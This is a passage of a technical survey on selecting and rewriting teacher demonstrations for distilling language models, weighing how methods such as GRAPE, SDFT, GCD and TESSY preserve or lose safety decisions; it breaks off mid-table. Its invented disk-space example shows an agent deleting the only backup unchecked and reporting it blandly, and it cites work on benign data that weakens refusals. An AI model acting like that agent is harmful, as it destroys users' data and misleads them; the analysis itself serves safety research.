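Several newer scores are designed to pick answers that the student can learn from but that aren't too familiar to it. When Yang, Lai and colleagues selected solutions by their ratio of rank to surprisal, the Qwen2.5-7B student scored 53.2, nearly seven points more than with the solutions it found most likely.

Just, Ko and Jia still use likelihood, but they score each step of a solution separately, given only the prompt and the few steps before it, and average the results. They argue that the solution to a new problem rarely resembles a whole training solution, while its individual steps often resemble steps the student has seen. This method improved accuracy by up to 9.4 points over scoring the whole solution.

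Scoring by step could give an agent's decision more weight, but it could also leave out the reason for it. Suppose a 400-token run has eight steps, and the last is a ten-token question to the user. The question makes up 2.5% of the tokens but 12.5% of the stepwise score. However, the student scores each step with only the last few steps as context. If the note about the backup came earlier than that, the student scores the question without the reason for asking it.

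Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, look for solutions on which the student's loss would fall fastest. The exact rate requires gradients, so they estimate it from the student's predictions:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t \lVert \pi_t - \delta(y_t)\rVert^2}{\ell}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the student's distribution over the next token, $\delta(y_t)$ puts all the probability on the teacher's token, and $\ell$ is the average loss. A higher value means faster learning. Choosing only the fastest-learned solution would leave almost no variety, so the method also penalises selections that differ too much from the full pool. The method outperformed GRAPE and other selection methods across several students and reasoning tasks.

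For the earlier student, which gave "delete" a probability of 0.7, "check" 0.2 and "ask" 0.1, this estimate is 0.39 for "delete", 0.71 for "check" and 0.58 for "ask". Unlike likelihood, it ranks deletion last. As with the rank-based ratio, that happens only because caution is unusual for this student. These scores measure how new a decision is to the student, and a new decision may be better or worse than the student's own.

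### A refusal against a compliant answer

An invented example shows how a safety decision affects an answer's likelihood. A pool contains two answers to a harmful request, one that refuses and one that complies. The student gives the refusal's first token a log-probability of −4.6 (a probability of about 1%) and the compliant answer's first token −0.1 (about 90%). In both answers, each of the next 100 tokens has a log-probability of −0.5.

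The refusal has a total log-likelihood of −54.6 and the compliant answer −50.1, so GRAPE keeps the compliant answer. When the wording of both answers is equally familiar to the student, GRAPE selects the decision the student is already more likely to make. It therefore gives more refusals to students that already refuse reliably and more compliant answers to those that need to learn to refuse.

In practice, the wording will rarely be equally familiar. If the refusal's later tokens are more probable than the compliant answer's by an average of $\delta$ in log-probability, its lead in total score is

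$$\Delta = -4.5 + 100\,\delta$$

A style difference $\delta$ of 0.045 per token is enough to cancel the effect of the decision. A $\delta$ of 0.1 shifts the total by 10, more than twice as much as the decision does. The table shows the outcome in four cases. The compliant answer scores −50.1 in total and −0.50 per token in all of them.

| Refusal | Total | Per token | Chosen by total | Chosen by average |
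|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally familiar wording | −54.6 | −0.54 | Comply | Comply |
| Wording more familiar by 0.1 | −44.6 | −0.44 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Wording less familiar by 0.1 | −64.6 | −0.64 | Comply | Comply |
| Equally familiar wording, but only 20 tokens after the opening | −14.6 | −0.70 | Refuse | Comply |

In the last row, the short refusal scores higher on total probability because it has fewer token probabilities to multiply, but lower on the per-token average because its unlikely opening makes up more of the text. Neither result depends on whether the request deserved a refusal.

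If $\delta$ varied from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the compliant answer would be chosen about 67% of the time. That is closer to 50% than to the roughly 99% implied by the student's own 90-to-1 preference for the compliant opening. Whether an answer complied or refused would therefore have little effect on its selection, with a slight bias towards the student's existing habit.

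Style differences of this size are common between teachers. In the results from Yang, Lai and colleagues given earlier, the average surprisal of six teachers' mathematics solutions ranged from 0.55 to 1.36 per token for a single student. With such a varied pool, GRAPE would mostly choose answers by their teacher's style, and the student would also be trained on the decisions in those answers. If the teacher whose style is closest to the student's also gives the most reckless answers, the student will learn from them.

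Drawing all the candidates from one teacher would reduce this problem but bring back the other one. Because the candidates would have similar wording, their likelihood would depend more on the decision, and selection would favour the decision the student would already make. That is also the setting in which Just, Ko and Jia found likelihood most reliable for mathematics.

### The nearest safety measurements

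*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct safety test, though it selects tokens instead of answers. It leaves a token out of the loss if the student assigns it a probability below 0.4 (a perplexity above 2.5), which removes roughly 20% to 24% of tokens. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on Python problems, its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but barely changed with masking these tokens.

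On AdvBench, a standard safety test, the model refused 98.5% of harmful requests before training, 98.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.7% after training with masking. Ordinary fine-tuning did not lower the refusal rate, so there was no drop for masking to prevent. The Python problems also contained no refusals for masking to remove, so the test shows little about demonstrations that do involve a safety decision.

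On such demonstrations, the rule could remove the token that carries the teacher's decision. In the earlier four-token reply, only "ask", at 0.1, falls below 0.4, so the student would train on the teacher's wording but not on its decision. The rule would also remove the refusal opening in the example above, at 1%. Wu and colleagues also found that masking changed a Llama model's weights far less than ordinary training did (0.55 compared with 17.75). That would suit a developer who wants to preserve a student's existing caution, but not one who wants to teach the student something new.

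Training on familiar text seems to weaken a model's existing refusals less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, with training on the model's own answers to the same instructions. Training on its own answers made the model slightly safer after one pass and slightly less safe after more, while training on Dolly's answers reduced safety much more. But the two sets of answers differed in content as well as familiarity, and the comparison did not involve choosing among several teachers.

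The choice of training examples can affect a model's safety even when none of them involves a harmful request. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. After training on them, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Ordinary toxicity filters and safety judges have difficulty detecting such examples.

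*DataShield* (2026) tries to find risky training examples by measuring how far each one shifts the model's internal activity along a direction that separates complying from refusing. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples weakened the model's safeguards, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring helped preserve them. It is an open question whether GRAPE tends to keep or discard the risky examples.

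### Filter for the decision, then rank by likelihood

The simplest remedy is to stop likelihood from choosing the decision at all. A developer first discards every answer that makes the wrong decision, and only then picks the most likely of those left. If $A(x)$ is the pool of answers to prompt $x$, and $d^*(x)$ is the decision the prompt calls for, the chosen answer is

$$\hat y = \underset{y\in A(x),\; d(y)=d^*(x)}{\arg\max}\; S_{\text{avg}}(y)$$

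Zhang and colleagues did this for correctness when they removed wrong answers from the UltraInteract pool before ranking. In the invented example, the filter would remove the compliant answer, leaving only refusals to rank by likelihood. The right decision can also come in words the student finds likely. Lee and colleagues had a small Qwen student write its own refusals and used a safety guard to check them. The approved refusals had an average perplexity of 1.55 for that student, compared with 7.35 for a teacher-written safety dataset.

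The filter can only be as accurate as the judge it relies on. A safety guard can often recognise a refusal of a plainly harmful request. In the disk-space run, though, the right decision depends on the contents of the note, so the judge has to read the whole trajectory. If it saw only the final message that 40 gigabytes had been freed, it might well approve the run that destroyed the backup.

The pool may also contain no answer with the right decision. This is most likely on prompts where every available teacher shares the student's weakness. The student most needs the lesson on those prompts, so the developer has to find or write a better answer rather than drop them.

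Even among answers that make the right decision, choosing the one the student finds most likely may select the weakest. This could mean choosing a stock refusal over one that explains the danger, or a run where the model asks a routine question over one where it opens the note and tells the user these are the only backups. Both runs end with the model asking the user, so a filter that checks only the final choice would accept either. Requiring the answer to include the check and the reason would help, but it would make the judge's task harder and leave fewer answers to choose from.

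Finally, the student may not learn a decision even if the filter keeps it in the data. In the invented example, the student initially gives the refusal's opening a probability of 1%, and that opening is one of 101 tokens in the loss.

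## Having the student rewrite the reference answer

When no existing answer combines the right decision with wording typical of the student, a developer can show the student a teacher's answer and have it write its own version. Yang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) to reduce forgetting. Chat models trained on a narrow task often became worse at other tasks and less likely to refuse harmful requests, and SDFT prevented much of this damage. The experiments tested whether the student kept its old safety behaviour, but not whether it could learn a new decision from a teacher.

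### How SDFT works

The student starts out as a finished chat model. For each training example, it receives the instruction and the dataset's answer, labelled as a reference, with a request to use the reference as a guide and write its own response. If $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the reference and $f_\theta$ the student before training, the rewrite is a sample

$$\tilde y \sim f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y)$$

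The prompt includes the reference answer only while the student is rewriting it. During training, the prompt contains only the instruction, and the student learns to produce its rewrite $\tilde y$ with the ordinary SFT loss.

Because a rewrite can go wrong, Yang and colleagues check it before using it. For mathematics, they extract its final answer, $a(\tilde y)$, and compare that with the dataset's. If the two differ, they train on the original text:

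$$\hat y = \begin{cases}\tilde y & \text{if } a(\tilde y)=a(y)\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They mention simple heuristics for checking rewrites in general, but mathematics is the only case they spell out.

The rewrites often change more than the wording. One instruction asks for three types of machine learning algorithm. The dataset's answer lists them in a sentence, while the student's version explains each one. In a function-calling example, the student copies the call exactly and adds a description of what it does.

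### The student's old safety survived

Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, trained with LoRA. To measure safety, Yang and colleagues gave the model harmful requests from AdvBench, first alone and then with a jailbreak, a fixed string of text designed to make a model comply. The table gives the percentage of safe responses under jailbreak, which was 88.9% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Contents | Plain fine-tuning | SDFT |
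|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions | Function calls | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| MagiCoder | Code | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Alpaca | General instructions | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| LIMA | General instructions | 58.1 | 78.1 |
| OpenHermes | Mostly GPT-4 answers, with refusals removed | 61.5 | 87.5 |

Without the jailbreak, 99.8% of the model's responses were safe before training. Plain fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered this to 82.1%, and SDFT lowered it to 87.1%. On OpenFunctions, 98.3% of responses were safe after plain fine-tuning and 99.2% after SDFT.

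The student also learned the tasks about as well from rewritten answers. Its accuracy on function calls rose from 19.6% to 34.8% with the original OpenFunctions answers and to 36.6% with the rewrites. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with the original answers and to 34.4% with the rewrites. Mixtures of original and rewritten answers gave intermediate results, and safety improved as the share of rewrites increased.

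The model trained on GSM8K recovered the smallest share of its lost safety, possibly because Yang and colleagues trained it for longer. They made five passes through the whole GSM8K training set, but only two passes through 2,000 examples for Dolly.

The safety score comes from keyword matching on stock refusal phrases. A response that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions can count as safe, and a refusal in unusual words can count as unsafe. *SafeSteer* (2026) adds a judge model to a similar phrase list to correct both kinds of error. Keyword matching may favour SDFT somewhat, because a student trained on its own writing is more likely to keep its usual refusal phrases. This probably can't explain the whole 46-point gap on Dolly, but it makes its exact size uncertain.

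These datasets consist mainly of answers to ordinary tasks. Llama-2-chat already refused harmful requests, and training on the rewritten answers changed that behaviour less than training on the originals did. OpenHermes is the clearest example because its creators had filtered out refusals, so the student could hardly have learned to refuse from it.

When a student rewrites an answer, its own habits can influence the decision as well as the wording. Llama-2-chat refuses readily, so its influence would favour caution. A student that deletes files without checking would tend to make a cautious teacher's answers less cautious.

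To test whether a new decision survives rewriting, researchers would need to have a student that usually makes the wrong choice rewrite demonstrations of the right one. Yang and colleagues did not run this experiment. Lee and colleagues also point out that SDFT needs safe reference answers, which are not available for harmful prompts. A teacher model could write them, but the student's rewrites would still need testing.

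### Trying the student's own answer first

In SDFT, the student sees the reference even for problems it could have solved alone. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, show it the reference only when it needs help:

1. The student answers the problem ten times without seeing the teacher's solution. If any answers are correct, one of them, picked at random, goes into the training set.
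2. If all ten are wrong, the student reads the teacher's solution and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own way. Again, the training set gets one of the correct answers.
3. If those attempts also fail, the teacher's original solution goes in unchanged.

They applied this to about 48,000 mathematics problems. Most of the training text came from the student's unaided answers.

| Student | Own answer | Retold answer | Original solution |
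|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28,752 (60%) | 11,620 (24%) | 7,634 (16%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26,947 (56%) | 16,335 (34%) | 4,719 (10%) |

With the ordinary SFT loss, Qwen averaged 23.2% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the original solutions and 30.3% after training on the new set. Llama scored 15.4% before training, 11.4% after training on the originals and 19.1% after training on the new set.

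The highest scores came from combining the new data with a weighted loss, which multiplies each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token. This raised Qwen to 42.0%, compared with 36.6% for the weighted loss on the original solutions. The weighting also changes how strongly a demonstration can push the student towards an unlikely decision. If the student gives the demonstrated token a probability of $p$, the gradient for that token's score has magnitude

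$$1-p \;\text{ with ordinary SFT}, \qquad p\,(1-p) \;\text{ with the weighted loss}$$

In the earlier four-token reply, the student gave "ask" a probability of 0.1. Ordinary SFT gives that token a gradient of 0.9, nine times the gradient for a token with a probability of 0.9. The weighted loss gives both tokens a gradient of 0.09, so an unfamiliar decision no longer gets a larger update than familiar wording.

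Trying the student's own answer first also makes the check more important. In mathematics, a correct unaided answer is usually good to train on. But for the disk-space request, a check that tested only whether space was freed would accept the student's own run, in which it deletes the archives. The process would then never use the teacher's run, even as a reference.

### Training the rewriter by reinforcement learning

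An answer the student writes with a reference in view may still be one it would rarely write from the question alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, address this by training a separate rewriter. It is a copy of the student with a small LoRA add-on, which they train by reinforcement learning: the rewriter produces ten versions of each answer, and training makes the versions with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a version is

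$$r = g\,\bigl(1+\lambda_{\text{fit}}\,r_{\text{fit}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\,r_{\text{div}}\bigr)$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and a judge model accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_{\text{fit}}$ is higher for text that is more likely under the original student given only the question, and $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards variety among the accepted versions. After this training, the rewriter produces one version of each demonstration, and the original demonstration replaces any version with $g = 0$.

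Wang and colleagues trained student models on mathematics and compared their method with SDFT and *Mind the Gap*, using the same check for all three. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training data | Mathematics | Other subjects | Rewrites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | – |
| Original solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | – |
| SDFT | 19.8 | 40.3 | 66.3% |
| *Mind the Gap* | 20.3 | 40.4 | 67.4% |
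| Learned rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 | 75.0% |

The learned rewriter kept most of the gain in mathematics and avoided much of the loss in other subjects. Removing the likelihood reward, $r_{\text{fit}}$, lowered its score in those other subjects from 43.2 to 39.4, which removed most of its advantage there. The rewriter also worked outside mathematics. The judge and answer check accepted 70.5% of its rewrites of medical answers, compared with 71.0% for a rewriter trained on medical data.

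Because a rewriter is easy to reuse, developers might be tempted to apply it to demonstrations that contain safety decisions. Those decisions can be lost if the gate doesn't check for them. Suppose two versions of the disk-space run pass a weak gate, one in which the agent asks the user and one in which it deletes the archives, and the student assigns the second a higher likelihood. Wang and colleagues standardise likelihoods within each group before converting them to rewards. With only two accepted versions, $r_{\text{fit}}$ would be about 0.73 for deleting and 0.27 for asking, however small the difference in likelihood. This training would therefore reward the rewriter for reversing the decision, which SDFT might do by accident.

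Wang and colleagues did not measure refusals. They say the method does not target safety behaviour, and they recommend testing the rewritten data and comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning. They also did not compare the judge's assessments of reasoning with human assessments.

### Keeping the text but softening the targets

A developer can avoid bad rewrites altogether by leaving the reference answer unchanged. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, do this with Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), published in October. Ordinary SFT treats the demonstrated token as the only right one at each position. GCD instead takes its targets from a copy of the student that has the whole reference answer in its prompt and an instruction to repeat it. The student sees only the question and the reference tokens so far, and learns to match the copy's probabilities:

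$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ is the copy, whose weights move 1% of the way towards the student's after each update. Because the copy is given the answer, it usually assigns the highest probability to the reference token, but it leaves some probability on other words the student might naturally use.

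Zhu and colleagues trained four models on tool use and three sets of science questions. GCD's average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than ordinary SFT's. After training on tool use, the models' average scores on five general benchmarks were also higher with GCD than with SFT, by less than one point in every case.

GCD builds on a January 2026 method that shares the name Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning with the 2024 method but works differently. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the student answer from the question alone, then train it to match a copy of itself that is also given a demonstration. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of tool-calling problems unaided and 100% when given the right demonstration, so the copy can be a much better guide than the student alone.

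That method works less well when the student has almost no knowledge of a subject, because most of its own attempts are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about news too recent to be in its original training data. It scored 10.3% with the January method, 36.8% with SFT and 38.0% with GCD.

They also looked at tokens in the tool-use data where the copy was uncertain about the reference token even with the answer in its context. On average, the student gave those reference tokens a probability of 0.10 before training, 0.94 after SFT and 0.86 after GCD. The alternatives included "mass" for "weight", which is mostly a change of wording, and "get" for "create", which can name different commands.

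The same softening could leave some probability on the wrong safety decision. If "ask" in the disk-space run followed these averages, a student that sampled from its probabilities would choose something else 14% of the time after GCD and 6% after SFT. A student that always took its most likely token would usually ask in both cases, but the GCD student ranked another token above the reference at about 10% of the positions studied.

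GCD keeps the decision in the training text but may teach it less firmly. Zhu and colleagues did not test this on safety decisions. The changing copy may also make the student more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this happened when models repeatedly learned from themselves, even when they started from safe answers. Ordinary SFT on 20 of those safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and learning from a frozen teacher did not increase it. GCD is partly protected because its text comes from a fixed reference, but its target probabilities still change during training.

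### Three rewrites of the disk-space run

A mathematics rewrite has a final answer to match, but most other text does not. One of the SDFT paper's examples explains how to take part of a list in Python. The original answer is correct, but the student's rewrite wrongly states that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list, when it returns only the second from the end. Matching a final answer could not catch this error, because the explanation has none.

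A safety decision is harder still to check, since part of it may be an action the agent did not take. Suppose the student rewrites the teacher's disk-space run in three ways:

| Rewrite | What the agent does | Final message |
|---|---|---|
| Decision kept | Opens the note and deletes nothing | "The note says these archives are the only backup. I haven't deleted anything. Should I move them to another disk?" |
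| Decision softened | Opens the note and deletes nothing | "I found 40 GB of old archives. They might be backups. Shall I delete them?" |
| Decision reversed | Deletes the archives without opening the note | "I removed some old archives and freed 40 GB." |

The softened version still ends in a question, but it omits the reason for asking and proposes the harmful action. A user who doesn't know what the archives are could easily say yes. Common checks would probably treat the three versions as follows:

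| Check | Kept | Softened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the final message contain a stock refusal phrase? | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Does a safety guard approve the final message? | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Did the run free the disk space? | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Are the archives still there? | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Do the actions and reasons match the teacher's? | Accept | Reject | Reject |

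Checking whether the agent finished the task does the most harm here, because it accepts only the run that destroys the backup. Such checks are reasonable for other purposes, such as training agents to recover from mistakes. The method in *Agent-Reflex* (2026) restores the environment to its state before an error and keeps the agent's new attempt if it completes the task. To use this method for the disk-space request, a developer would have to define success to include preserving the only backup, which requires knowing the right decision in advance and writing a test for it.

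A judge model can assess text that has no fixed answer, but its verdict depends on the criterion it uses. In *SHARD* (2026), a model reframes its own responses to safety prompts, and only those that a judge considers more helpful than the originals are used for training. This can filter out needlessly unhelpful refusals. But if a judge with the same criterion saw only the final messages from the disk-space runs, it might prefer the reversed version, because that version appears to have done what the user wanted.

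Only the last check in the table accepts the good rewrite and rejects both bad ones. To apply it, a judge with the whole trajectory has to compare what the agent checked, what it did or left undone, and what it told the user with the teacher's run. A rewrite that passes can still turn the teacher's doubt into confidence without changing the action, and even a faithful paraphrase may carry over other traits of the teacher.

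### What happens when a rewrite fails

If the check works, it rejects the reversed run and the teacher's original replaces it. This protects the decision in the data, but a student is more likely to reverse or weaken a decision it would not have made itself. The demonstrations it has the most to learn from are therefore the most likely to stay in the teacher's wording.

Suppose the student already agrees with the teacher on 80 of the 100 safety demonstrations in a dataset. Suppose also that its rewrites keep the teacher's decision 95% of the time when it agrees and 40% of the time when it disagrees.

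| | Demonstrations | Successful rewrites | Failed rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student agrees | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Student disagrees | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The disagreements make up 20% of the demonstrations but 75% of the failed rewrites. If the developer falls back to the originals, most of the text still in the teacher's wording will show decisions the student doesn't yet make. If the developer drops the failed rewrites instead, disagreements fall to less than 10% of the remaining data.

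The results from Zhao and colleagues show a similar pattern in mathematics. The teacher's solutions had an average log-probability of −184 for problems Qwen could solve alone and −296 for problems it couldn't solve even after reading the solution, so the teacher solutions that stayed in the data were also the least familiar to Qwen. Part of the difference may come from length, because these are totals for whole solutions and harder problems tend to need longer ones. Replacing teacher solutions with Qwen's unaided answers raised the average from −184 to −83, but replacing them with retold answers raised it only from −281 to −259.

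Dropping failures can change which problems remain. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a mathematics dataset made by sampling answers from a model and keeping the correct ones, and found that more than half of the hardest problems in the original training set were missing. But when Wang and colleagues dropped the quarter of their examples whose rewrites had failed, the student's mathematics score fell only from 21.1 to 20.3, and its score in other subjects rose slightly. Many mathematics problems teach overlapping skills, so the remaining ones can partly make up for those dropped. Dropping failures could do more harm if a dataset contains only a few demonstrations of an agent stopping because of something it read in a note.

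Lee and colleagues measured this selection effect on safety, though without reference answers. In one comparison, the student answered each prompt five times with no instruction to refuse, and the prompt stayed in the dataset only if a safety guard approved all five answers. If a student answers safely with probability $\alpha$, the prompt survives with probability $\alpha^5$. That is 77% when $\alpha$ is 0.95 and 3% when it is 0.5, so the filter removes most of the prompts on which the student needs training. Their safety score averages the rates of harmful responses and needless refusals, so lower is better. Training Qwen3-8B on the filtered answers raised its score from 19.6% to 21.3%. When they instead told the student to refuse harmful prompts while writing the data, the score fell to 4.5%.

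Giving the student more attempts at a rewrite seems like an easy solution. In the example above, a student that keeps an unfamiliar decision 40% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts more than 99% of the time. But extra attempts also give an imperfect check more chances to accept a bad rewrite. Let $q$ be the share of rewrites that keep the decision and $f$ the share of bad rewrites that the check wrongly accepts. If the check accepts every good rewrite, the share of accepted rewrites with the wrong decision is

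$$\frac{(1-q)\,f}{q+(1-q)\,f}$$

With an $f$ of 5%, about 0.3% of accepted rewrites are wrong when the student keeps the decision 95% of the time, but about 49% are wrong when it keeps the decision only 5% of the time. A check that looks accurate across the whole dataset can therefore leave a large share of wrong rewrites among the demonstrations whose decisions the student changes most often.

Falling back to the original text avoids that error but may create a misleading pattern. If most demonstrations are in the student's style and the remaining teacher-written ones are mainly about stopping or asking, the student could learn to associate caution with the teacher's wording. It might then behave cautiously when it began a response in the teacher's style and follow its old habits when it began in its own. The earlier Mode A and Mode B experiment showed that a student can link a teacher's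 influence to a label in the prompt, but whether it would link a safety decision to a writing style is untested.

Developers can instead use disagreement between student and teacher to decide where to train hardest. In *JudgeMix* (2026), an expert model supplies an action for each step of an agent's run, and a judge checks the action the student would have taken. Training corrects the student strongly when its action fails, but does not force it to copy the expert when its action is valid. In the disk-space run, this method would leave alone the student's way of listing folders and concentrate on its failure to open the note, provided the judge counted skipping the note as a mistake.

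## Splitting the writing between teacher and student

When the student rewrites a whole answer, it can change the decision along with the wording. The two models could instead write the demonstration together, with the teacher supplying the substance and the student the phrasing. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced such a method, called TESSY. Training on TESSY's demonstrations improved a student's programming, while training on the teacher's own responses made it worse. But TESSY treats expressions of hesitation as phrasing, so in the disk-space run the student, rather than the teacher, would write the words that signal a pause to check.

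### How TESSY divides the writing

TESSY is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they give a final answer. Huang and colleagues sort the tokens of that thinking into two kinds. Capability tokens, such as code and numbers, help to solve the task. Style tokens, such as "wait" and "but", set the tone or connect one step to the next. Each token $y_i$ should come from the model suited to it:

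$$y_i \sim \begin{cases} P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is a capability token}\\ P_{\text{student}}(\cdot) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is a style token}\end{cases}$$

To separate style from capability, the teacher first marks the style phrases in about 100,000 excerpts of each model's thinking. It is told to mark transitions, filler and tone-setting phrases, including any that express hesitation, but not reasoning or problem-solving steps. Huang and colleagues use these labels to train two small classifiers. One detects where the student's text switches from style to capability, and the other detects where the teacher's text switches from capability to style.

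The models then take turns:

1. The student begins, because responses usually open with a stock phrase such as "Okay, let's see". It writes 20 tokens, and the program deletes everything from the first capability token onwards.
2. The teacher continues from the text that remains. It also writes 20 tokens, and the program deletes everything from the first style token onwards.
3. The models alternate until the thinking ends. If a classifier finds no boundary within the 20 tokens, the same model keeps writing.
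4. The student writes the whole final answer.

Finally, the developer trains the student on the finished text with ordinary SFT. The teacher's weights don't change. In the main experiment, the teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens.

### Results against plain teacher data

The teacher in that experiment was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the student was Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues generated 80,000 responses to programming-contest questions and trained for up to nine passes. The table gives scores on three programming benchmarks and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

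| Training data | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| Student's own answers, best of five | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 | 66.8 |
| Student's answers, written with the teacher's in view | 51.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 62.3 |
| Teacher's responses | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

The method in the third row is close to SDFT, which worked well for Llama-2-chat in 2024 but made this reasoning model worse on every test in the table. TESSY also lowered scores at first, and they did not recover until the third pass, so a developer who ran a short trial might have abandoned it.

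Sharing the thinking was only half of the method. Huang and colleagues also varied who wrote the final answer, with these results on OJBench:

| | Teacher writes the final answer | Student writes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the thinking | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| Both share the thinking | 11.9 | 25.4 |

Only the full method scored higher than the untrained student, which scored 18.8. This is a problem for safety because a model refuses or asks the user in its final answer, and having the teacher write that answer lowered the score by more than 13 points.

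The benefit also depends on how different the teacher is from the student. TESSY's lead over plain teacher data was about 17 points with GPT-OSS, but 3.45 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.07 with a larger Qwen3 model. For a less thoroughly trained student, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, plain GPT-OSS responses raised the OJBench score from 5.8 to 11.4, and TESSY raised it to 12.5.

### Handing over once

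In *Making Complex Reasoning Student-Friendly*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) switch writers only once. The teacher begins a solution, and the student takes over when it is confident enough, as measured by the entropy of its predictions and the probability it assigns to the teacher's reasoning. The student finishes the solution, then rewrites all of it in its own style while keeping the teacher's high-level reasoning. On six reasoning benchmarks, this method worked better than training on fixed teacher solutions or on the student's own successful ones.

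A confident student can still be wrong. Most agents would start the disk-space task by listing the largest folders, so the student would find the teacher's opening familiar and might take over before the teacher reached the note. The rule would hand over earliest to a student that had no doubts about deleting, because a student torn between deleting and asking has higher entropy, which would keep the teacher writing for longer. If the teacher opened the note first, the unfamiliar step could delay the hand-over, but the student might still drop that step in the final rewrite.

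### Editing the student's own drafts

REDIST reverses the order, so the student writes a draft and the teacher edits it. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents the method for questions that come with documents containing the evidence.

The student makes four attempts at each question. If any are correct, the teacher receives one of them and improves its reasoning without being given the answer. If all four are wrong, the teacher receives one of them with the correct answer and repairs the reasoning to reach it. A frozen copy of the student then reads the draft and each edited version. A version passes if the copy reaches the correct answer from its reasoning, and the program keeps the passing version that makes that answer most probable. If no repaired version passes, the student trains on the answer alone.

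With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, revisions to correct drafts changed about 1% of the tokens, while repairs changed about 30%. Starting from the student's draft still made a large difference. When the teacher wrote new reasoning without seeing the draft, a Qwen3-8B student's accuracy on 2Wiki, a benchmark it had not trained on, fell from 68.6% to 48.3%.

Li and colleagues trained four students on 4,000 questions from another benchmark, MuSiQue. Each cell below gives accuracy on MuSiQue, then on 2Wiki. The fourth column shows results for selection by likelihood, the method GRAPE uses.

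| Student | Before training | Answers only | Most likely teacher solution | REDIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 / 22.5 | 55.8 / 44.0 | 51.9 / 63.5 | 58.0 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2 / 51.6 | 56.2 / 47.9 | 54.6 / 60.0 | 58.4 / 68.6 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 22.5 / 51.8 | 51.4 / 36.8 | 54.5 / 61.0 | 55.9 / 62.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 42.5 / 64.3 | 57.8 / 44.9 | 57.1 / 68.2 | 60.8 / 72.3 |

REDIST had the highest MuSiQue score for every student, and the highest 2Wiki score for all but Qwen3-4B, where selecting by likelihood scored half a point higher. That exception is probably noise, because the error intervals for Qwen3-8B were about six points wide, and REDIST beat likelihood selection for Qwen3-4B on both benchmarks when Li and colleagues trained on 2Wiki instead. With intervals that wide, REDIST's small leads on MuSiQue may also be noise. Its 8.6-point lead for Qwen3-8B on 2Wiki is more convincing.

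For safety decisions, the outcome would depend on what the developer supplies as the correct answer. If it were "40 GB freed", REDIST would probably keep the deletion, as the earlier completion check would. If it were "ask before deleting", the selection step might help, because the frozen student leans towards deleting and only a trace that made the reason for asking very clear would be likely to change its answer. But of the 1,625 MuSiQue questions Qwen3-8B got wrong, 621 ended up with an answer and no reasoning. A safety demonstration with the same flaw would ask the user without having found out why it should.

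### When the words of doubt count as style

None of these three papers measures safety. TESSY tests programming, mathematics and science; the ICLR paper tests reasoning; and REDIST tests question answering. What follows is an inference from how TESSY works.

Suppose a developer used TESSY on the disk-space run, with a student that rarely checks before acting:

| Part of the run | Teacher alone | Teacher and student together |
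|---|---|---|
| Finding the files (capability) | "The archives take up 40 GB." | Teacher: "The archives take up 40 GB." |
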